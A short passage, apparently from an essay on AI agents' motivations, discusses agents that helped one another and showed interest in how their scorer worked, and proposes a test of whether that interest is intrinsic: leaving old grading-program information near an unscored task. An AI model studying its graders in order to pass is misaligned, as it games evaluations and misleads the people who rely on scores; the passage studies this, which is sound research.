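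Some of their behaviour is harder to explain as a means to a high score. Agents volunteered for experiments that might make them fail their own tasks, so that the others could learn something. Many worked to make the whole group more capable even when this didn't help with their own task. Perhaps they cared about every agent's score, or had picked up the habits of human teams from their training text. Or being useful to other agents may have helped so often in training that they came to value it for itself, as the system in the maze came to value keys.

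The same could be true of their interest in the scorer. Knowing how graders work was useful in that test, so an agent that had learned to care about it would have behaved much like one that only wanted to pass. Researchers could tell the two apart by giving agents an unscored task, leaving harmless information about an old grading program nearby, and seeing whether any stopped work to read it.
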